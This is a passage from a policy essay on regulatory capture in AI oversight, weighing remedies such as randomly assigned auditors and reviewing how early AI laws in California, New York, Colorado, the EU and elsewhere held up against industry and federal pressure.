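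The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American frontier law existed. The interviews are good evidence of which tactics insiders had noticed, but they cannot establish how well the tactics worked. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It found 249 examples of 27 tactics in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The most common tactics involved shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws.

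Supporters of regulation can reply that weak oversight is also a form of capture. Carpenter calls it "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules that the public needs. By that definition, a legislature that leaves AI unregulated because developers lobbied it has been captured. This is a good reply to the view that having no regulator is safe, but a weaker argument for entrenchment, because an entrenched agency could end up enforcing weak rules that are hard to strengthen.

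### Depending on the developers

A government AI office would need the developers' help from its first day, since they have the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing in a similar way, and let the company's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain a new flight-control system to the agency, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

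Some of the dependence is financial. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that certain government posts need outside money, which companies can supply. Another expected companies to compete for the officials who wrote the first AI rules.

Developers also write bills, and critics have accused Anthropic's draft of covering too many companies and of giving the government too little power. The first complaint resembles Stigler's account of capture, and the second describes corrosive capture. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Legislators could ask Anthropic which duties in its bill would change its own practices.

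### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Hiring restrictions.** Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners approved more applications from law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. A ban on such moves is therefore most useful where an official can impress a future employer by being lenient.

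Such a ban also makes recruitment harder, so an AI regulator could pay former staff for the time they are barred from the industry. Paying 20 departing specialists $400,000 each for a one-year ban would cost $8 million, or 8% of a $100 million budget.

**A funded public advocate.** Many American states pay an office to represent customers when electricity companies ask for higher prices. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's office produced most of the savings from reviews of the companies' earnings. But an advocate can lose repeatedly, as the Agriculture Department usually did when it opposed higher railway rates before the Interstate Commerce Commission.

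An AI advocate would need access to confidential test results and the right to take the regulator to court. It would have a harder job than Florida's advocate, because electricity customers all want lower bills, while the public is divided over how much risk to accept from AI.

**A separate incident investigator.** A regulator that investigates an accident may have to admit that it approved something dangerous. Congress assigned airline accident investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made the board fully independent under a 1974 law. The board can only recommend rules. In 1988 it urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require fire detection and extinguishing systems in certain cargo holds, but the agency refused. The agency required them only after a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet plane in 1996, killing 110 people.

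Independence therefore produced an honest warning but did not make the regulator act on it. An AI law could require the regulator to answer each recommendation publicly by a deadline. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes specialist groups to respond to developers' reports, with rules to keep a developer's staff out of cases involving their employer.

**Randomly assigning auditors** is the remedy with the best experimental support. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and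 the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the effect. Inspectors can also measure a chimney's emissions again, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

Random assignment would still stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. If one of six auditors is lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can hire that one every year. Under random assignment, it would have a 1 in 216 chance of getting the lenient auditor three years in a row. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose competing private regulators. They accept that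 these regulators could collude with the companies that pay them, but argue that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

When a regulator has to publish reasons for its decisions, courts can overturn the bad ones. The Supreme Court upheld the Interstate Commerce Commission in about 93% of its cases from 1936 to 1940, but only 74% from 1946 to 1950. Even after one ruling struck down higher railway charges for grain that had come part of the way by barge, the commission allowed similar charges on other barge traffic, and the barge companies had to sue again. Publishing reasons therefore helps most when someone can afford to keep challenging the decisions, which is another argument for a public advocate.

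The terms of a scheduled review can favour one side. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to review its limits on media ownership every two years and repeal any that were no longer necessary. Media companies relied on that instruction in court, and in 2002 a federal court struck down one limit and sent another back to the commission for reconsideration.

Reviewers of AI regulation should therefore check whether each rule is too weak as well as whether it is too strict. They should come from outside both the agency and the industry, and should publish how many new developers applied for a licence, how many got one and how long they waited compared with established companies. Restrictions on entry could expire unless Congress renewed them, while the duties to test models and report incidents stayed in force whatever the reviewers found.

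## How the first AI laws have held up under pressure

No AI regulator is old enough for anyone to know whether the industry has captured it. But companies, governors and the White House have already tried to block or weaken most of the first AI laws, and the results give some early evidence about which designs survive. Opponents may do best before a law takes effect, when nobody has yet paid to comply with it or benefited from it. Laws that cover only frontier developers may also do better than laws that cover every business using AI, because fewer businesses have a reason to oppose them.

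### California and New York

California's SB 1047 was narrow but strict. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of the state's Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The duties therefore seem to have mattered more to him than the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law took effect three months after Newsom signed it and is still in force.

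New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year, as Kathy Hochul did with the RAISE Act in December 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. Talks stalled at first, but legislative leaders then won back some of what she had cut, according to City & State (2025).

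Hochul signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. By then it had lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, its annual outside audit and its protection for whistleblowers, and the maximum fines had fallen by 90%. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that the state also gained some powers. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write rules, including ones that add reporting duties, and large developers must help fund it. They can't develop or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew at least every two years.

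Supporters of lasting oversight might reasonably prefer some of this to what they lost, because California's law gives its agency no comparable power to write rules.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered far more businesses. It applied to AI that helped decide who got a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or a place at school, and it required companies to take steps to prevent these systems from discriminating. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

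Companies objected to the cost, and many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the law. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the state violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says no court had ruled on the suits when Colorado rewrote the law. These accounts can both be right if the April order only paused enforcement without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

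By then a task force convened by the governor had spent six months working on a replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and passed it eight days later, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law would have taken effect.

The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, though companies can still be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws. It also drops annual impact assessments and formal risk-management programmes, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) calls among the most burdensome requirements. From January 2027, companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. If the decision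 goes against them, they can ask for an explanation and for a person to review it.

Colorado's legislature cut the law's duties much more than its scope. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement law still covers more decisions than California's comparable rules do, including those about insurance and public benefits.

The lopsided votes suggest few legislators were willing to defend the original law. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time. The law also made little allowance for hospitals, insurers and lenders that already follow detailed federal rules. Legislators could have fixed these faults without abandoning the impact assessments. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

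### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and it became law as part of an "omnibus", an act that amends several rules at once. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

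The Commission had a good practical reason for the delay, since standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that they complied. The omnibus also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images, from December 2026. Still, postponing a duty once shows companies that the legislature might do so again, and they now have until December 2027 to ask for another delay.

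### Cases that ran the other way

Two months after New York dropped its audits, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which has since become law with its audits intact. The audits begin only in 2028, so opponents have plenty of time to seek their removal. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto the bill, but that he signed it.

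Utah's HB 286 shows that a narrow bill can fail too. It would have applied only to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the state Senate after the White House's letter of 12 February. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters, although Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost his primary the same day.

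### Promises without a law behind them

Companies can abandon their own commitments much more easily. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, since one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on, but the risk of falling behind was the main reason people had doubted the pledge.

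California's SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because it largely lets each company decide how strict its safety framework is.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and that deadline is the accord's first real test. A company that misses it might be embarrassed but would owe no fine under the accord.

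### The fight over state laws

Congress could override all of these state laws, and opponents of state regulation have been pushing it to do so since 2025. Senator Ted Cruz led the first attempt, a provision in that year's budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In the Senate's version, states that kept enforcing them would have lost federal money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise on a five-year ban had collapsed the day before, and even Cruz voted against the provision once it had no chance of passing. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

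On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Four days later, EPIC's director pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that an executive order can't block state laws by itself. The order can still make it expensive for a state to keep an AI law, through lawsuits and lost grants.

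The White House then asked Congress for a national standard that would displace burdensome state laws. In its framework of 20 March 2026, it also opposed creating any new federal body to write rules for AI in general, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). If Congress followed both recommendations, it would remove the duties in those state laws without giving any new agency the power to replace them.

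Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered states more in return. Their draft Great American AI Act, published on 4 June, would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models, while imposing federal duties on the largest developers. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them.

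Two industry associations supported the draft, while labour unions and consumer groups attacked it. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI also attacked it, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

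The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, narrowed the freeze to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In those areas, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect children. But the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no expiry date for this section, so the narrower freeze might have been permanent. The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive, yet the summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Developers and states would have had to resolve that conflict in court.

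On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won the House, Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, which would leave in force state laws more protective than the bill. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not signed on.

A federal floor is simple to apply when a state law is stricter or weaker in every respect, but few state laws are. Suppose the final bill keeps its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and still gives whistleblowers little protection. California's SB 53 allows 15 days but protects whistleblowers. If judges compared the two laws one duty at a time, California would lose its deadline and keep its protections. If they compared the laws as a whole, they could uphold or strike down all of SB 53. The bill should specify which comparison judges should use.

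The industry has also begun to make an economic case against state AI laws. The trade group that opposed Connecticut's bill estimates that preempting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is weak evidence of what state laws cost because it depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. But it suggests how lobbyists will argue as governments come to rely on the industry's taxes.

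None of these attempts had displaced a state frontier law by December 2026. Their indirect effects are harder to measure. The White House letter probably helped stop Utah's bill, and the Justice Department's lawsuit may have sped up Colorado's rewrite of its law, though legislators there had been trying to change it for two years.

### What the cases have in common

| Law or promise | Whom it covers | Time from enactment to effect | Enforcer | Outcome |
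|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Frontier developers | Never enacted | Attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 3 months | Attorney general | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Many businesses that make or use AI | 20 months, extended to 25 | Attorney general | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Many businesses that make or use AI | 7 months | Attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
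| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 12 months | Attorney general and a new state office | Lost its strictest duties but gained rulemaking power |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 | The state, with private auditors | Enacted with its audits |
| Utah HB 286 | Frontier developers and large chatbots | Never enacted | The state | Died in the Senate |
| EU general-purpose duties | Providers of AI models | 12 months | European Commission | Began on schedule |
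| EU high-risk duties | Many industries | 24 to 36 months, extended to 40 to 48 | Mainly national authorities | Delayed |
| White House accord | Six companies | No legal effect | Nobody | Untested |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | One company | Immediate | Anthropic | Dropped after 29 months |

The table fits the idea that laws are most vulnerable before they take effect. Legislators delayed or weakened enacted laws four times (Colorado's twice, New York's once and the EU's once), each time before the affected duties began. They have not cut back SB 53 or the EU's general-purpose duties since those began.

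But those two have not been in force for long, so the pattern could easily be luck. By early December 2026, the laws had spent a combined 86 months waiting to take effect and 27 months in force, leaving out the recent Illinois and Connecticut laws and counting the EU's two sets of duties separately. If the risk were the same in both periods, we would expect about 1.3 cuts in those 27 months, with a 28% chance of none. New York's amendments were part of the bargain that got the law signed, so they arguably don't count as a later cut. Without them, the chance of no cuts rises to 39%.

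The evidence on breadth is mixed too. Both of the broad laws that had time to attract organised opposition were weakened, and in March 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's. Of the six narrow measures, SB 53, SB 315 and the EU's general-purpose duties survived intact, while the other three failed or lost important parts. The strictness of a law's requirements explains more of the results. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned the release of dangerous models, and neither ban survived. Colorado kept most of its law's scope but dropped the most demanding duties. Utah's bill is the exception, because the White House opposed it even though it would have required little more than SB 53 did.

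The choice of enforcer explains almost nothing, because attorneys general enforce both the laws that held up and the ones that didn't. Not every cut was a result of the industry's power. The EU really was short of standards, and the sponsor of Colorado's law agreed that it had gone too far. There are so few cases that counting even one or two of these changes as repairs would alter the pattern.

The RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement law both take effect on 1 January 2027. The case for short gaps between enactment and effect will be much stronger if legislators leave both laws alone for the next few years, and weaker if they cut either one back once companies have begun to comply.
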